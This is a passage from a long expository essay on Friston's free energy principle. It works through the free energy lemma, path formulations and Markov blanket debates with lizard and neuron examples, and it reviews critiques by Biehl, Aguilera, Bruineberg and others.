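The *free energy lemma* is the claim that internal and active states flow down F. In the 2013 version, the internal state at each moment encodes the belief. Friston's proof compares the lemma with the averaging argument, which shows that the states flow down the surprisal. Since F is surprisal plus a divergence, both can be true only if the divergence has no slope. Friston concluded that the divergence must be at its minimum and that the belief must therefore equal the posterior. This step later drew objections.

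The neuron example shows why the lemma needed revising. When the reading is 25 °C, the neuron's expected rate is 10 spikes a second, but at a given moment its rate might be 12. By the map above, a rate of 12 encodes a belief centred on 26.8 °C. The actual distribution of outside temperatures at that reading is still centred on 26 °C, so the divergence is 0.4 nats. The divergence would shrink if the rate fell, so its slope is not zero. The flow down the surprisal therefore differs from the flow down F at that moment.

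Versions from 2019 on use the expected internal state given the blanket. Friston's 2019 monograph marks it in bold type to distinguish it from the system's actual internal state. The belief at a reading of 25 °C is then always the one that matches a rate of 10, whatever the neuron is doing, so the divergence stays at zero and F equals the surprisal. *Some Interesting Observations* acknowledges that the 2013 paper failed to specify this.

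The repair makes the lemma easy to prove, but it attributes the inference to the system's average behaviour. *Some Interesting Observations* accepts this, and compares it to the way neuroscientists average a brain's electrical responses over many presentations of the same stimulus. Such averages are useful in the laboratory, but a lizard's response to a single encounter with a hawk depends on what its neurons are doing at the time.

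### Exact and approximate inference

The system performs *exact* Bayesian inference because q is defined as the posterior. The expected internal state therefore encodes a belief, but the definition doesn't specify how to read it. We could read the neuron's belief because all the distributions were Gaussian, so a mean and a variance described it completely. For a real animal, the distribution of external states might have several peaks, and nobody could write down a formula for it.

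To get a formula, one can assume that the belief has a certain shape, usually a bell curve, and treat the internal states as its mean and perhaps its variance. In this *approximate* inference, the evidence bound is generally above zero and need not be constant, so the flow down F only approximates the flow down the surprisal. The 2019 monograph calls the free energy *particular* when the belief is the exact posterior and *variational* when the belief has an assumed form.

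*Some Interesting Observations* concludes that the principle does not state that systems minimise variational free energy as they settle into a steady state. They can only be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". So a zero bound is guaranteed only for a belief that nobody can write down, not for an explicit one.

### Whole paths instead of states

The steady state is a strong assumption, since no fixed set of frequencies describes both a tadpole and the frog it becomes. A later formulation drops the assumption by assigning probabilities to whole paths, the histories a system can follow over some period. Here p\* gives how often each history would occur if the system ran many times from the same start. Ramstead and colleagues call this the simplest and most general form of the principle, and say that the earliest work on it already dealt with paths.

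A path's surprisal, called its *action*, depends on how far the random jostling must push the system away from its flow. If the lizard's body temperature starts at 34 °C and there is no jostling, it falls to about 31.5 °C in two minutes. This is the *path of least action*, the most probable one. To stay at 34 °C, the body would need random pushes that cancelled the flow for the whole two minutes. That path has 2 nats more action, so it is about one-seventh as probable.

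Paths also make the boundary easier to establish. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even without a steady state, internal and external paths are independent given the boundary's path if neither side directly influences the other and the random pushes on each are independent. The inside retains traces of the boundary's earlier states, but these add no information about the outside once we know the boundary's whole history.

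The rest of the argument has the same form as before. For each boundary path there is a most likely internal path and a distribution over external paths, and the belief is defined as that distribution:

q(external path) = p\*(external path | sensory path, active path)

The divergence between them is zero by construction, so F equals the action, and the same internal path minimises both. As with states, different boundary paths must have different most likely internal paths. Friston and colleagues cite a known condition under which this holds in linear systems. For nonlinear systems, they argue only that it holds for many of the possible maps between two spaces of paths.

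The result concerns the most likely path, but a noisy system usually follows a different one. Friston and colleagues therefore single out systems large enough for the noise to average out, because these always follow their path of least action. They argue that although single neurons are noisy, the combined activity of thousands is almost free of noise. The path version also describes a system's motion in less detail. Ramstead and colleagues note that, unlike the steady-state version, it does not give the specific form of the flow.

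### The link to maximum entropy

The *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is the rule that one should choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what one knows, because any other would assume something extra. Minimising F likewise favours the most spread-out belief that the energy term allows, because F is an average energy minus the entropy of the belief.

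Ramstead and colleagues go further and argue that the two principles are dual descriptions of the same system. The free energy principle describes, from the system's viewpoint, what its internal states imply about the outside. Maximum entropy describes, from an outside observer's viewpoint, which states the system is likely to be in. Suppose the observer knows only that the lizard's body temperature averages 30 °C with a variance of 2. Maximising entropy under these two constraints gives a bell curve, the same one that the lizard's temperature settled into. The curve's negative logarithm is the surprisal, so the function that constrains the observer's distribution is also the one that the system's dissipative flow descends.

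The duality expresses the free energy principle in terms familiar to physicists, but it does not supply the constraints. An observer has to measure the lizard's mean temperature and variance, or derive them from its physiology, before applying either principle to the lizard.

Ramstead and colleagues call this landscape an *ontological potential* because it describes what it is to be a given kind of thing. They add that one can read the steady-state density as the system's preferences. This reading brings back the dark-room problem, since a lizard that never left the cold would count as preferring it.

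### What the view explains, and running it in reverse

The main strength of the second view is that it explains why so many things can be described in the language of inference. If the model has to be in the brain, it is puzzling that similar descriptions seem to fit cells and even thermometers, which have no brain. On the second view, anything that interacts with its surroundings through a boundary tends to become correlated with them, and this correlation is enough to pair internal states with distributions over external ones. The same motion can then be described equally correctly as a physical flow down a surprisal or as a change in beliefs. Because the description is so general, it cannot distinguish a lizard from much simpler things. Ramstead and colleagues concede that it is uninteresting when applied to linear systems in which the most likely external state never changes.

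The view is also useful for design, because one can choose a steady state and derive a flow that leads to it, rather than start with a system and find its steady state. Suppose an engineer wants a heated box to stay near 30 °C with a variance of 0.5, and the jostling again has a strength of 1. The required dissipative flow is −2(x − 30), so the heater and cooler must together correct each degree of error at 2 °C per minute. For a system with a boundary, *Some Interesting Observations* recommends writing down a generative model, treating it as the desired steady-state density, and making the internal and active states flow down the resulting F. This is an advantage over a purely descriptive principle, because one can check whether the system approaches the chosen density.

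Running the argument in reverse, however, separates p_m from p\* again, as in any engineered agent. The engineer controls only the machine's internal and active states, while the world determines how the external and sensory states behave, so the two distributions may never match. Friston and colleagues describe a simulation of handwriting in the first of the two 2022 papers. The agent's model contains quantities that rise and fall in turn, like populations of predators and prey, and each pulls the finger towards a different point. The real external states are the joint positions of a simulated arm that obeys Newton's laws. The agent writes legible letters even though its model does not describe its world. It therefore has a model in the sense of the first view, and its success is not evidence that a system's model is its own long-run statistics.

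In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) reply that the distinction between the model and the process that generates the data matters only when someone programs a simulation, and that both are part of the scientist's description. They state that internal states do not encode the generative model, contrary to much of the literature. They trace the confusion to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network whose connections do encode one. On their account, internal states look as if they encode only the belief, q, and the system "entails" the model by behaving in accordance with it.

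This breaks with the 2005 theory, in which the strengths of connections in the cortex corresponded to the model's parameters. It also weakens the claim that the system infers anything. Ramstead and colleagues say they stipulate a divergence of zero, and they describe inference as "a useful explanatory fiction" that the object itself may or may not entertain. They call the generative model "a modeller's map" of the system and its surroundings, which would make the model a biologist's description rather than the lizard's long-run behaviour.

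## Third view: the model belongs to the scientist

If the generative model belongs to the scientist, the belief q and the model p_m are both parts of a description, which a biologist might use to predict when a lizard will bask. Philosophers call this position *instrumentalist* because it treats a scientific model as a tool for predicting and organising observations. A *realist* holds that good models are also at least approximately true of the things they describe. Van Es (2020) takes the instrumentalist side in *Living models or life modelled?*, arguing that the models scientists use to understand organisms should be kept separate from any models organisms use to get around.

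### One lizard, two models

The best reason to leave the model with the biologist is that behaviour does not determine it. The lizard in the earlier examples believes that its surroundings are warm with probability 0.973 after a high reading and 0.692 after a low one. Two biologists could explain these beliefs with different models (figures rounded):

| | Prior for warm | High reading if warm | High reading if cold | Surprisal of a low reading |
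|---|---|---|---|---|
| First biologist | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.347 |
| Second biologist | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.693 |

When beliefs are exact, p_m(η, s) = q(η | s) × p_m(s). One can therefore keep the lizard's beliefs fixed, choose any frequencies for the readings, and work out a matching prior and likelihood. If the lizard's actions depend only on its current belief, watching it in its usual surroundings will never favour one biologist's model over the other's. But after a low reading, its free energy is 1.347 nats under one model and 0.693 nats under the other.

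The belief is no easier to identify. A biologist who sees only that the lizard seeks the sun after low readings can assume that it believes more strongly that it is cold but also loses more by moving, and predict the same behaviour. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) cites a general result of this kind, the *complete class theorem*. Under certain assumptions, any procedure that makes decisions to limit some loss is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayesian description that fits an animal is therefore weak evidence that the animal contains a Bayesian model.

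Leading advocates of the principle accept much of this. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) point out that we can model a physical system as following a trajectory even if the system does not calculate it. In computational phenotyping, a scientist assumes that an animal is an ideal Bayesian observer and adjusts p_m to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible.

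But Ramstead and colleagues also assume that a system is its "own best model", so that the scientist's model is the joint distribution of the states of the system and its surroundings, p\*. A biologist who is wrong about the local climate has a model, p_m, that differs from p\*. Treating the two as one distribution makes it hard to say what the biologist has got wrong.

### Mathematics before anyone applies it

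Andrews argues more generally, distinguishing a model's *structure*, such as a set of equations, from its *construal*, the interpretation that connects the structure to something in the world. In 1910 the chemist Alfred Lotka published equations for chemicals that speed up their own production. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations for predatory fish and their prey in the Adriatic. The equations describe chemicals or fish only under a particular construal.

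Andrews proposes using "free energy principle" only for a structure, "an empty formalism", and "FEP model" for that structure together with a construal. Differences in construal would then explain how writers have drawn conflicting accounts of the mind from one principle, some materialist and some dualist, some holding that the brain represents its world and others denying it.

Old interpretations can also survive when a structure moves to a new field. Richard Feynman's free energy was a physical quantity, but to interpret variational free energy the same way is *reification*, the mistake of treating a feature of a model as a feature of the thing modelled. Andrews sees the same risk with generative models. If a biologist describes a lizard with these equations, the lizard "entails" a generative model by assumption, so we learn nothing measurable about lizards from this.

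Andrews also criticises van Es for conflating several kinds of model. Many scientific models, such as Lotka's equations or a scale model of a bridge, are not generative models, so what is true of scientists' models in general need not be true of p_m.

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, think Andrews takes too much content out of the principle. A general model of sexual reproduction is still about reproduction even though it describes no particular species. They argue that the principle is similarly a general model of how systems stay distinct from their surroundings. The disagreement is partly over whether the term "free energy principle" includes the claim that organisms have Markov blankets and steady states, or only what follows once a system has both.

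### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

As with the model, we can ask whether the boundary between a system and its world is in the lizard or in the description. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that writers on the principle have used the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. In Judea Pearl's original work, on graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These are the variables that matter to a statistician estimating it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a *Pearl blanket* and compare it to a contour line, which helps people read a map but does not exist on the ground.

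A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real feature of the world that the model records, as a map records a river. From about 2012, Friston and others began to use Markov blankets to describe the physical boundary of an organism, such as a cell's membrane, and to write that the organism ceases to exist if it loses its blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support Friston blankets, which need their own arguments. They do not object to looking for such boundaries.

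They illustrate the difficulty with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor can make a patient's leg move by tapping the knee with a hammer, the patient can move it deliberately, or a bystander can kick it:

doctor's intention → hammer tap → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← bystander's kick

Take the motor command from the patient's brain as the internal state. Its blanket includes the hammer tap, because the tap is another cause of activity in the spinal neurons. If we know that those neurons fired, learning that the doctor tapped the knee makes it less likely that the patient meant to move. The blanket also changes with the variables we put in the graph:

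| Variables | Markov blanket of the motor command |
|---|---|
| As drawn | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer tap |
| Without the spinal neurons | Patient's intention, leg movement, hammer tap, bystander's kick |
| With the stretching of the tendon added between tap and neurons | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, tendon stretch |

All three rows can be true of the same patient at once. If the blanket were the patient's boundary, the hammer would be part of that boundary until somebody measured the tendon. Adding detail does not produce a natural stopping point. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who notes that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the ions at the last gate.

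Once an investigator has listed the variables, data can still show that a proposed blanket fails to separate the inside from the outside. But the investigator chooses both the list and which variables count as internal. In his 2013 simulation of particles in a fluid, Friston designated the eight most strongly coupled particles as internal, and traced the blanket from their electrochemical influences while ignoring the Newtonian forces between them. He and his colleagues later acknowledged the problem: "There is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition."

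### Inference with a model and inference within one

Bruineberg and colleagues connect the two kinds of blanket to two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, somebody uses a model to work out what they cannot observe. The user may be a scientist, an animal, or both at once. Bruineberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thomas Parr and others recorded people's brain activity and eye movements to find out which model of a visual scene the people's brains were most likely using. One model was a program on the scientists' computer, and the scientists attributed the other to the people looking at the scene. Any blankets in either model are Pearl blankets, which simplify the calculation.

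In *inference within a model*, the organism is one part of a network that also includes its surroundings, and its internal states come to track the rest of the network. Nobody uses the model, and the scientist only observes. Researchers who identify the model with a system's long-run behaviour pursue this programme. It requires Friston blankets because the organism must really be a separate part of the network.

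According to Bruineberg and colleagues, anyone who wants to get from the mathematics to real boundaries has three options. A literalist can hold that the world is itself a network of nested blankets, but the equations do not prove this bold metaphysical claim. A realist can hold that blankets in a good model represent real boundaries, but needs a reason to prefer one of many possible graphs, and once the realist has that reason, the blanket adds little to it. Counting only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy does not help, because that description also fits devices as simple as the governor of a steam engine. An instrumentalist avoids these problems by treating the blanket as a useful way to describe a system, but then cannot use it to settle where an organism or a mind ends.

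Maxwell Ramstead rejects the distinction. In *The empire strikes back* (2021), he argues that there are only Markov blankets, which have different properties in different mathematical settings. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same number whether we are working with the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, or the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. In the same way, a blanket in a fixed graph and a blanket in a system that changes over time are the same kind of object. He also holds that the free energy principle is compatible with instrumentalism, on which inference with a model and inference within one do not differ in any robust way. Scientists can use the framework to build models of nature's boundaries, then compare those models by their evidence and improve them, but the framework does not prescribe where the boundaries lie.

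The analogy supports part of what Bruineberg and colleagues say. A proof that nothing lies between 1 and 2 among the natural numbers does not carry over to the real numbers, and they object in the same way to carrying results from Pearl's graphs over to organisms. Comparing models by their evidence would not always identify a boundary either, because the graphs with and without the spinal neurons can predict the remaining variables equally well. Any preference between them would have to rest on simplicity or on further measurements. Ramstead's instrumentalism answers the charge of reification, but it offers only a useful description of a boundary. That is less than he and his co-authors offered in 2019, when they called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological".

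### Can an idealised model be true?

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism about models built on the principle by arguing that realists do not require a model to be literally true. They find the opposite assumption throughout this debate, in an argument they call the *literalist fallacy*. It concludes that realism about these models is false because the models simplify and distort organisms. Galileo learned how real objects move by reasoning about frictionless planes, which do not exist, and Kirchhoff and colleagues treat variational free energy as the same kind of idealisation. On their view, an organism need not compute F for the model to resemble it in a way that matters, which is how both avoid surprising states. They also treat the steady state as an idealisation. No human body returns to exactly the same condition, but its temperature stays close enough to 36.5 °C for the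 idealisation to be informative.

They also accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of overlooking the possibility that a blanket represents a real boundary indirectly. Bruineberg and colleagues do consider that possibility in the published article, under the name of realism, and ask what would justify starting from one graph rather than another. Kirchhoff and colleagues answer that all science involves interpretation and that interpretation need not be arbitrary. This is true, but it does not justify starting from any particular graph.

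Their argument shows that idealisation does not refute realism. It leaves open whether p_m is in the lizard, because "realism" has two meanings here. Van Es uses it for the view that organisms implement the model, while Kirchhoff and colleagues use it for the view that the scientist's model is approximately true of organisms. One can be a realist about planetary orbits in the second sense without supposing that planets contain equations. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree with van Es that the generative model is a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations between an organism's behaviour and its world.

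They go further for brains, quoting Jakob Hohwy's view that a system literally performs approximate inference if its states are close to those it would have if it computed the exact answer. By that standard, a lizard that stored only its two posterior probabilities would be performing inference, but there would still be no fact about which biologist was right about its model. The same problem limits the argument, in Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff's summary of their paper, that the success of active inference models of eye movements is initial evidence for realism. The two biologists' models predict the lizard equally well but cannot both be right about its prior, so success supports only those parts of a model that the predictions depend on.

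Friston and Michael Kirchhoff later debated idealisation in an exchange about Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). The exchange started from an old joke in which a physicist solves a farmer's problem, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston denies that the free energy principle has to idealise in this way. He writes that at the astronomer's scale the moon moves exactly as a spherical body would, although anyone landing on it needs to know where the craters are. Similarly, he argues, the activity of large populations of neurons can be exactly equivalent to inference under a generative model. "As if" then refers to a mathematical equivalence, and approximations enter only when somebody simplifies the equations further, for example to obtain predictive coding.

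In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts that the description is exact at a suitable scale, but only because the astronomer has placed the moon in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, by which a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track rises to the same height on the other. Friction and air resistance stop any real ball from doing so, so the law is valid only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff considers the comparison favourable to the principle.

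Friston's own example of the moon supports Kirchhoff, because tides push the moon a few centimetres farther from Earth each year and a model of two rigid spheres leaves this out. The equations of motion can be exactly equivalent to the equations of inference, but the claim that a brain obeys those equations is an approximation whose error somebody has to measure. A reader who commented on Kirchhoff's reply raised the separate problem that Galileo left out friction, a physical quantity, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds a description that physics does not contain. Ramstead and colleagues can answer that they mean only estimating a statistical quantity, and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief".

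### What is left to test

Supporters of the free energy principle accept that no experiment can refute it. Ramstead and colleagues say that trying to falsify it is a category error, like trying to falsify calculus. A mathematical claim can still fail if its proof is faulty, and some critics allege that this is the case here. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology", and adds that every proved theorem is one too. He contrasts it with a specific hypothesis about the cortex and thalamus, which could turn out to be false.

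Andrews thinks this should trouble nobody, because we do not ask what evidence supports an evolutionary algorithm, and we should judge each model built on the principle separately. But if a model's failure does not count against the principle, its success cannot count as evidence for the principle. Ramstead and colleagues say that when results are wrong, the mistake usually lies in the application, and that the specific model "does most of the heavy lifting". The specific model should then also get most of the credit for correct results. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, worries that "we may explain nothing in practice" when we try to understand everything in principle.

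According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two practical uses remain. A researcher can look for the generative model that best explains how something behaves, or can start from a generative model and build an agent that behaves accordingly. In their defence of generative modelling in physics, Ramstead and colleagues add that the principle tracks how a model depends on the thing it models, which makes interacting systems easier to analyse and explain. They also claim that a model built on the principle is the best possible one given what we know, because of the principle's link to maximum entropy, though the scientist still has to supply the constraints. These uses make the principle a method, which should be assessed by comparing it with other methods on the same problem.

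Experiments can still decide between particular models. The earlier example of a winter that makes warm and cold equally common would distinguish the two biologists' models, if the biologists could estimate the lizard's beliefs from its choices. Once the lizard has learned of the change, the first biologist's model predicts beliefs in warmth of 0.80 after a high reading and 0.20 after a low one, and the second's predicts 0.88 and 0.31. The experiment could rule out either model, but it would not test the free energy principle, because both biologists are using it.

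A result of 0.80 and 0.20 would also count against the view that the model belongs only to the biologist, because it would suggest that the lizard stores a separate prior. An instrumentalist could keep using the first biologist's model without accepting this, but could not then explain why changing one number in the description correctly predicts how winter changes the lizard.

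## Does it follow from existing that a system performs inference?

A biologist who describes a lizard as inferring the temperature makes a modest claim, and the lizard's behaviour can count for or against it. The physical argument behind the second view has a stronger conclusion, that the inside of anything that lasts must look as if it infers what is outside. The argument assumes that whatever lasts has a fixed long-run distribution, p\*, and that whatever is distinct from its surroundings has a Markov blanket in that distribution. From this it is meant to follow that the internal states of such a thing move as if they were lowering the free energy of a belief. Critics have attacked all of these claims. Friston and his co-authors have defended some and changed others, so an objection to the 2013 argument may not apply to the 2022 version.

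### Do lasting things have a fixed distribution?

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* takes the existence of a steady-state density as an axiom and acknowledges that systems with a steady state are a special case. That is enough for a piece of mathematics, but extending the conclusion to all lasting things requires a reason to think that they have a steady-state density.

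The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* that the free energy principle cannot fully describe living things. In a passage that the host reads out in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, she writes that the structures which channel energy through an organism depend on that flow of energy. A steel pipe keeps its shape whether or not water runs through it, but a cell has to keep replacing the molecules of its membrane, using energy that it could not capture without a membrane. The equation behind p\* lets the states of a system change but holds fixed the rule by which they change. In an organism, the activity that follows the rule also rebuilds the parts that determine the rule.

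Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raise a related objection from *enactivism*, the theory that what a situation means to an organism depends on the organism's history of interactions. Aguilera and colleagues, who cite them, agree that a free energy computed from average behaviour does not capture this history. On both Nave's account and theirs, organisms change which states they can occupy. A lizard embryo starts without skin sensors, and an adult that sheds its tail loses the muscles and nerve endings in it. A probability distribution needs a fixed list of possible states, so if the list changes during an animal's life, no single p\* covers that life.

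One reply, from *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, is that if a thing exists over a particular timescale, its density does not change over that timescale. This works well for some quantities, such as the lizard's body temperature in the earlier example. Less than 1% of a disturbance remains after ten minutes, while growth takes months. Over an afternoon, the temperature has time to settle many times, but the distribution it settles into hardly changes.

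A thing can exist while its probability density changes. An ice cube in a glass of water may exist for ten minutes and shrink the whole time. If we dropped a thousand cubes into a thousand glasses, the distribution of their sizes would change from minute to minute. Over a single second the distribution would be almost constant, but the cubes would not have settled into a steady state. A defender of the principle can deny that an ice cube is a "thing" in the required sense. But then having a steady state is part of the definition of a thing, and we have to check case by case whether something has one. We also have to check the surroundings, because the steady-state distribution p\* covers external states too. A lizard would fail the check if the afternoon turned into a cold night, even if the lizard itself stayed steady.

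The other reply uses the path version, in which neither Friston and colleagues nor Ramstead and colleagues assume a steady state. The ice cube still has a most likely path, which is to shrink. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) adds that many supposed counterexamples, such as flames and organisms, have moving boundaries, and that several objections arose because earlier work treated the boundary as static.

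Describing a system by its paths allows for probabilities that change over time. It is less clear that it allows for a changing list of states, because a path has to run through some space of possible states. One solution could be to list in advance every state the lizard might ever have, including those of a tail that has not yet grown back. Nave and the enactivists doubt that anyone could write such a list for a living thing, and the free energy principle does not supply one.

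### Wiring does not guarantee a blanket

Friston's 2013 paper described the Markov blanket by which states influence which, whereas later papers define it by conditional independence. In a causal network without loops, the right pattern of influence is enough to produce that independence. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) notes that work on the principle expected the same of systems that change over time. However, perception and action form a loop, so the result for networks without loops does not automatically apply to them.

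Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither condition implies the other. Their first example has one variable of each kind:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ds/dt = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + noise

da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + noise

dμ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + noise

Each variable returns towards zero at a rate of 1, every influence has a strength of −⅔, and the noise on each variable is independent with strength Γ = 1. The internal state is missing from the first two equations and the external state from the last two, so the wiring is right. The system settles into a four-dimensional bell curve, with surprisal

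ℑ = [118(η² + μ²) + 137(s² + a²) + 127(ηs + aμ) + 93(ηa + sμ) + 206sa − 36ημ]/255 + constant

If the blanket condition held, the surprisal with s and a fixed would be a sum of two parts, one containing only η and the other only μ. The term −36ημ prevents this. For a bell curve, the surprisal's second derivatives form the *precision matrix*, H, and an entry of H is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. Here the internal-external entry is −36/255, about −0.14.

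With the boundary held fixed, the internal and external states have a modest correlation of 0.15. If the internal state is one unit higher, the expected external state is 0.15 units higher. Someone who knows the boundary's present state exactly can therefore still learn something about the external state from the internal state.

We can see how the wiring and the statistics come apart by rewriting the influence of μ on η in terms of noise, circulation and precision. The flow is (Q − Γ)∇ℑ, so this influence is

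−Γ × H_ημ + Q_ηs × H_sμ + Q_ηa × H_aμ = 0.141 + 0.046 − 0.187 = 0

The influence is absent because three non-zero terms cancel. Terms can also cancel when there is direct influence. In another of their examples, Biehl and colleagues add direct links of strength −0.08 between the inside and the outside, tuned so that the internal-external entry of H is exactly zero. The system then has a perfect blanket in its probabilities even though its wiring has no boundary.

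In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that neither condition implies the other, but reply that the principle covers only systems that satisfy both. The four-variable system also breaks their rule against circulation between external or sensory states and active or internal states, because Q_ηa, which couples the external and active states, is −⅜ rather than zero.

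A theorem can have as many conditions as it needs, so this answers the charge of inconsistency. But it also means that the principle may not apply to a system that lasts, holds a steady state and has a boundary that every influence must cross. The path version handles this case better, because the inside and outside of the four-variable system are independent given the whole history of s and a, provided that their starting states were independent given the boundary's starting state.

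### How many systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera and colleagues asked how common the required structure is. They studied linear systems with weak couplings, the simplest kind that can show the necessary behaviour. Write C_ηs for the strength with which the sensory state influences the external state, and name the other couplings in the same way. With one variable of each kind, the internal-external entry of the precision matrix is approximately

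H_ημ ≈ −(C_ηs × C_μs + C_ηa × C_μa)/(4Γ)

The entry is non-zero whenever some part of the boundary influences both sides, unless the two products cancel. With Γ = 1 and all couplings equal to 0.1, it is only −0.005, so a weakly coupled system has an approximate blanket. A one-way loop makes the entry zero because no boundary state influences both sides: the outside influences the sensor, the sensor influences the inside, the inside influences the muscles, and the muscles influence the outside.

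The one-way loop looks like perception and action, but it breaks the rule about circulation. For weak couplings, circulation measures how unequal two influences are:

Q_ηa ≈ Γ(C_ηa − C_aη)/2

Without circulation, each influence must equal the one in the opposite direction. The wiring forbids the outside to influence the active state, so the active state cannot influence the outside either. In the same way, the sensory state cannot influence the inside. What remains is a chain:

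external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

with influences of equal strength in both directions at every link. A lizard built like this could not feel warmth in its neurons except by way of its muscles, and its muscles would have to affect its skin exactly as strongly as its skin affected them. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the conditions hold only in a narrow class of systems, and that the class leaves out the unequal exchanges of matter and energy that keep an organism different from its surroundings. Biehl and colleagues derive the same kind of chain without assuming weak couplings, and question whether "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names for its middle links.

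Friston, Da Costa and Parr defend the chain as a plausible picture of simple cell-like systems with short-range forces. They also allow external and sensory states to circulate together, as when sound makes an eardrum vibrate, and internal and active states to do the same, as in the rhythms that drive breathing. The outer links of the chain can then be unequal, and the inside can respond directly to the sensory state. But in the weakly coupled systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, this direct response must be much weaker than the ordinary couplings, and the sensory and active states must still influence each other almost equally. They add that they do not know how to connect this looser version with free energy minimisation.

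Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that wiring does not guarantee a blanket, and give an exact condition for bell-shaped distributions in linear systems. If the inside does not influence the outside, the two are independent given the boundary only when

Σ Q_ηi × H_iμ = 0

where i runs over every variable except η. In the four-variable system, the sum is 0.046 − 0.187 = −0.141. They extend the analysis to nonlinear systems, where the circulation between two variables may change with the system's state. If it depends only on those two variables, suitable wiring and independence still tend to go together. If it depends on a third, counterexamples become possible.

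Heins and Da Costa leave open whether qualifying systems are rare, because the answer depends on which systems we expect to find in nature. They suggest that real interactions are mostly local. Each variable would then circulate with only a few others and depend statistically on only a few others. In a large system, these two small sets would seldom overlap, so the sum would usually be zero.

If the links fall at random, the number of pairs weakens this argument. Suppose each external state circulates with ten variables out of a thousand, and each internal state depends on ten. Any given pair of lists has about a 10% chance of overlapping, so with 300 external and 300 internal states, nearly 9,000 of the 90,000 pairs would overlap. In a system ten times larger, with lists of the same length, each pair is less likely to overlap, but about 90,000 pairs would. Links between neighbours in space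 are not random, and they might produce fewer or more overlaps. Assuming that statistical dependence is local also comes close to assuming a blanket. Heins and Da Costa say that future work should check whether realistic models satisfy the condition.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) lists a further requirement of the principle besides the steady state and the blanket, a synchronisation map from the expected internal state to the expected external state. This requirement is easier to satisfy. Aguilera and colleagues find that many linear systems with enough internal and external states have such a map, whether or not they have a blanket. The inside of a system can therefore track the outside even if the system fails the principle's other conditions.

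### A divergence with no slope

Suppose a system does meet the conditions. The free energy lemma is the claim that internal and active states flow down F. Friston's 2013 proof of the lemma required D, the divergence of the belief q(η | μ) from the posterior p\*(η | s, a, μ), to have no slope with respect to a or μ. He concluded that D was at its minimum, and therefore that the belief equalled the posterior.

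Biehl and colleagues object that neither conclusion follows. The slope of D has to be zero at every value of a and μ, so D is constant. Since D does not depend on the internal state, the internal state cannot be minimising it. Even if D had a minimum, it could be above zero, because the available beliefs might not include the posterior.

Their example is a chain like the one above, in which every variable returns towards zero at a rate of 1 and every link has a strength of ½ in both directions. It has the right wiring, a blanket and no circulation, so it satisfies even the strictest version of the conditions. When the sensory state is s, the external state follows a bell curve with a mean of s/2 and a variance of 1. Now let the belief be a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a fixed mean, m. The divergence is

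D = ½(m − s/2)²

The divergence doesn't contain a or μ, so the lemma holds. But when s = 0, a belief centred on 10 has a divergence of 50 nats, and one centred on 100 has a divergence of 5,000. The internal state flows down F as the lemma requires, while the belief we attribute to it never changes and can be as inaccurate as we like. For this chain, the lemma holds only if the belief's mean doesn't depend on the internal state, because otherwise the divergence would have a slope in μ for at least some readings.

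In another of their examples, no belief makes the lemma true. The active state influences the external state, and the internal state is connected to nothing. Given the active state, the external state has a mean of a/4. The posterior therefore changes with a, but a belief that depends only on μ cannot change with it, so D must have a slope with respect to a. Friston, Da Costa and Parr can exclude this system because its external and active states circulate together, but they cannot exclude the chain for that reason.

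Both objections to the lemma apply only to the 2013 version, as Biehl and colleagues acknowledge. Later versions attach the belief to the expected internal state. The objection about wiring also applies to Friston's 2019 monograph, in which he still claimed that suitable wiring produces a blanket. The findings on how few systems qualify apply to any version that locates the blanket in the steady-state density. None of these objections affects an agent built to minimise free energy, because its designer does not need to derive the minimisation from the agent's existence.

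### What a constant gap leaves open

The reply from Friston, Da Costa and Parr, mentioned earlier, is that the divergence only has to be constant. If D equals a constant, c, then

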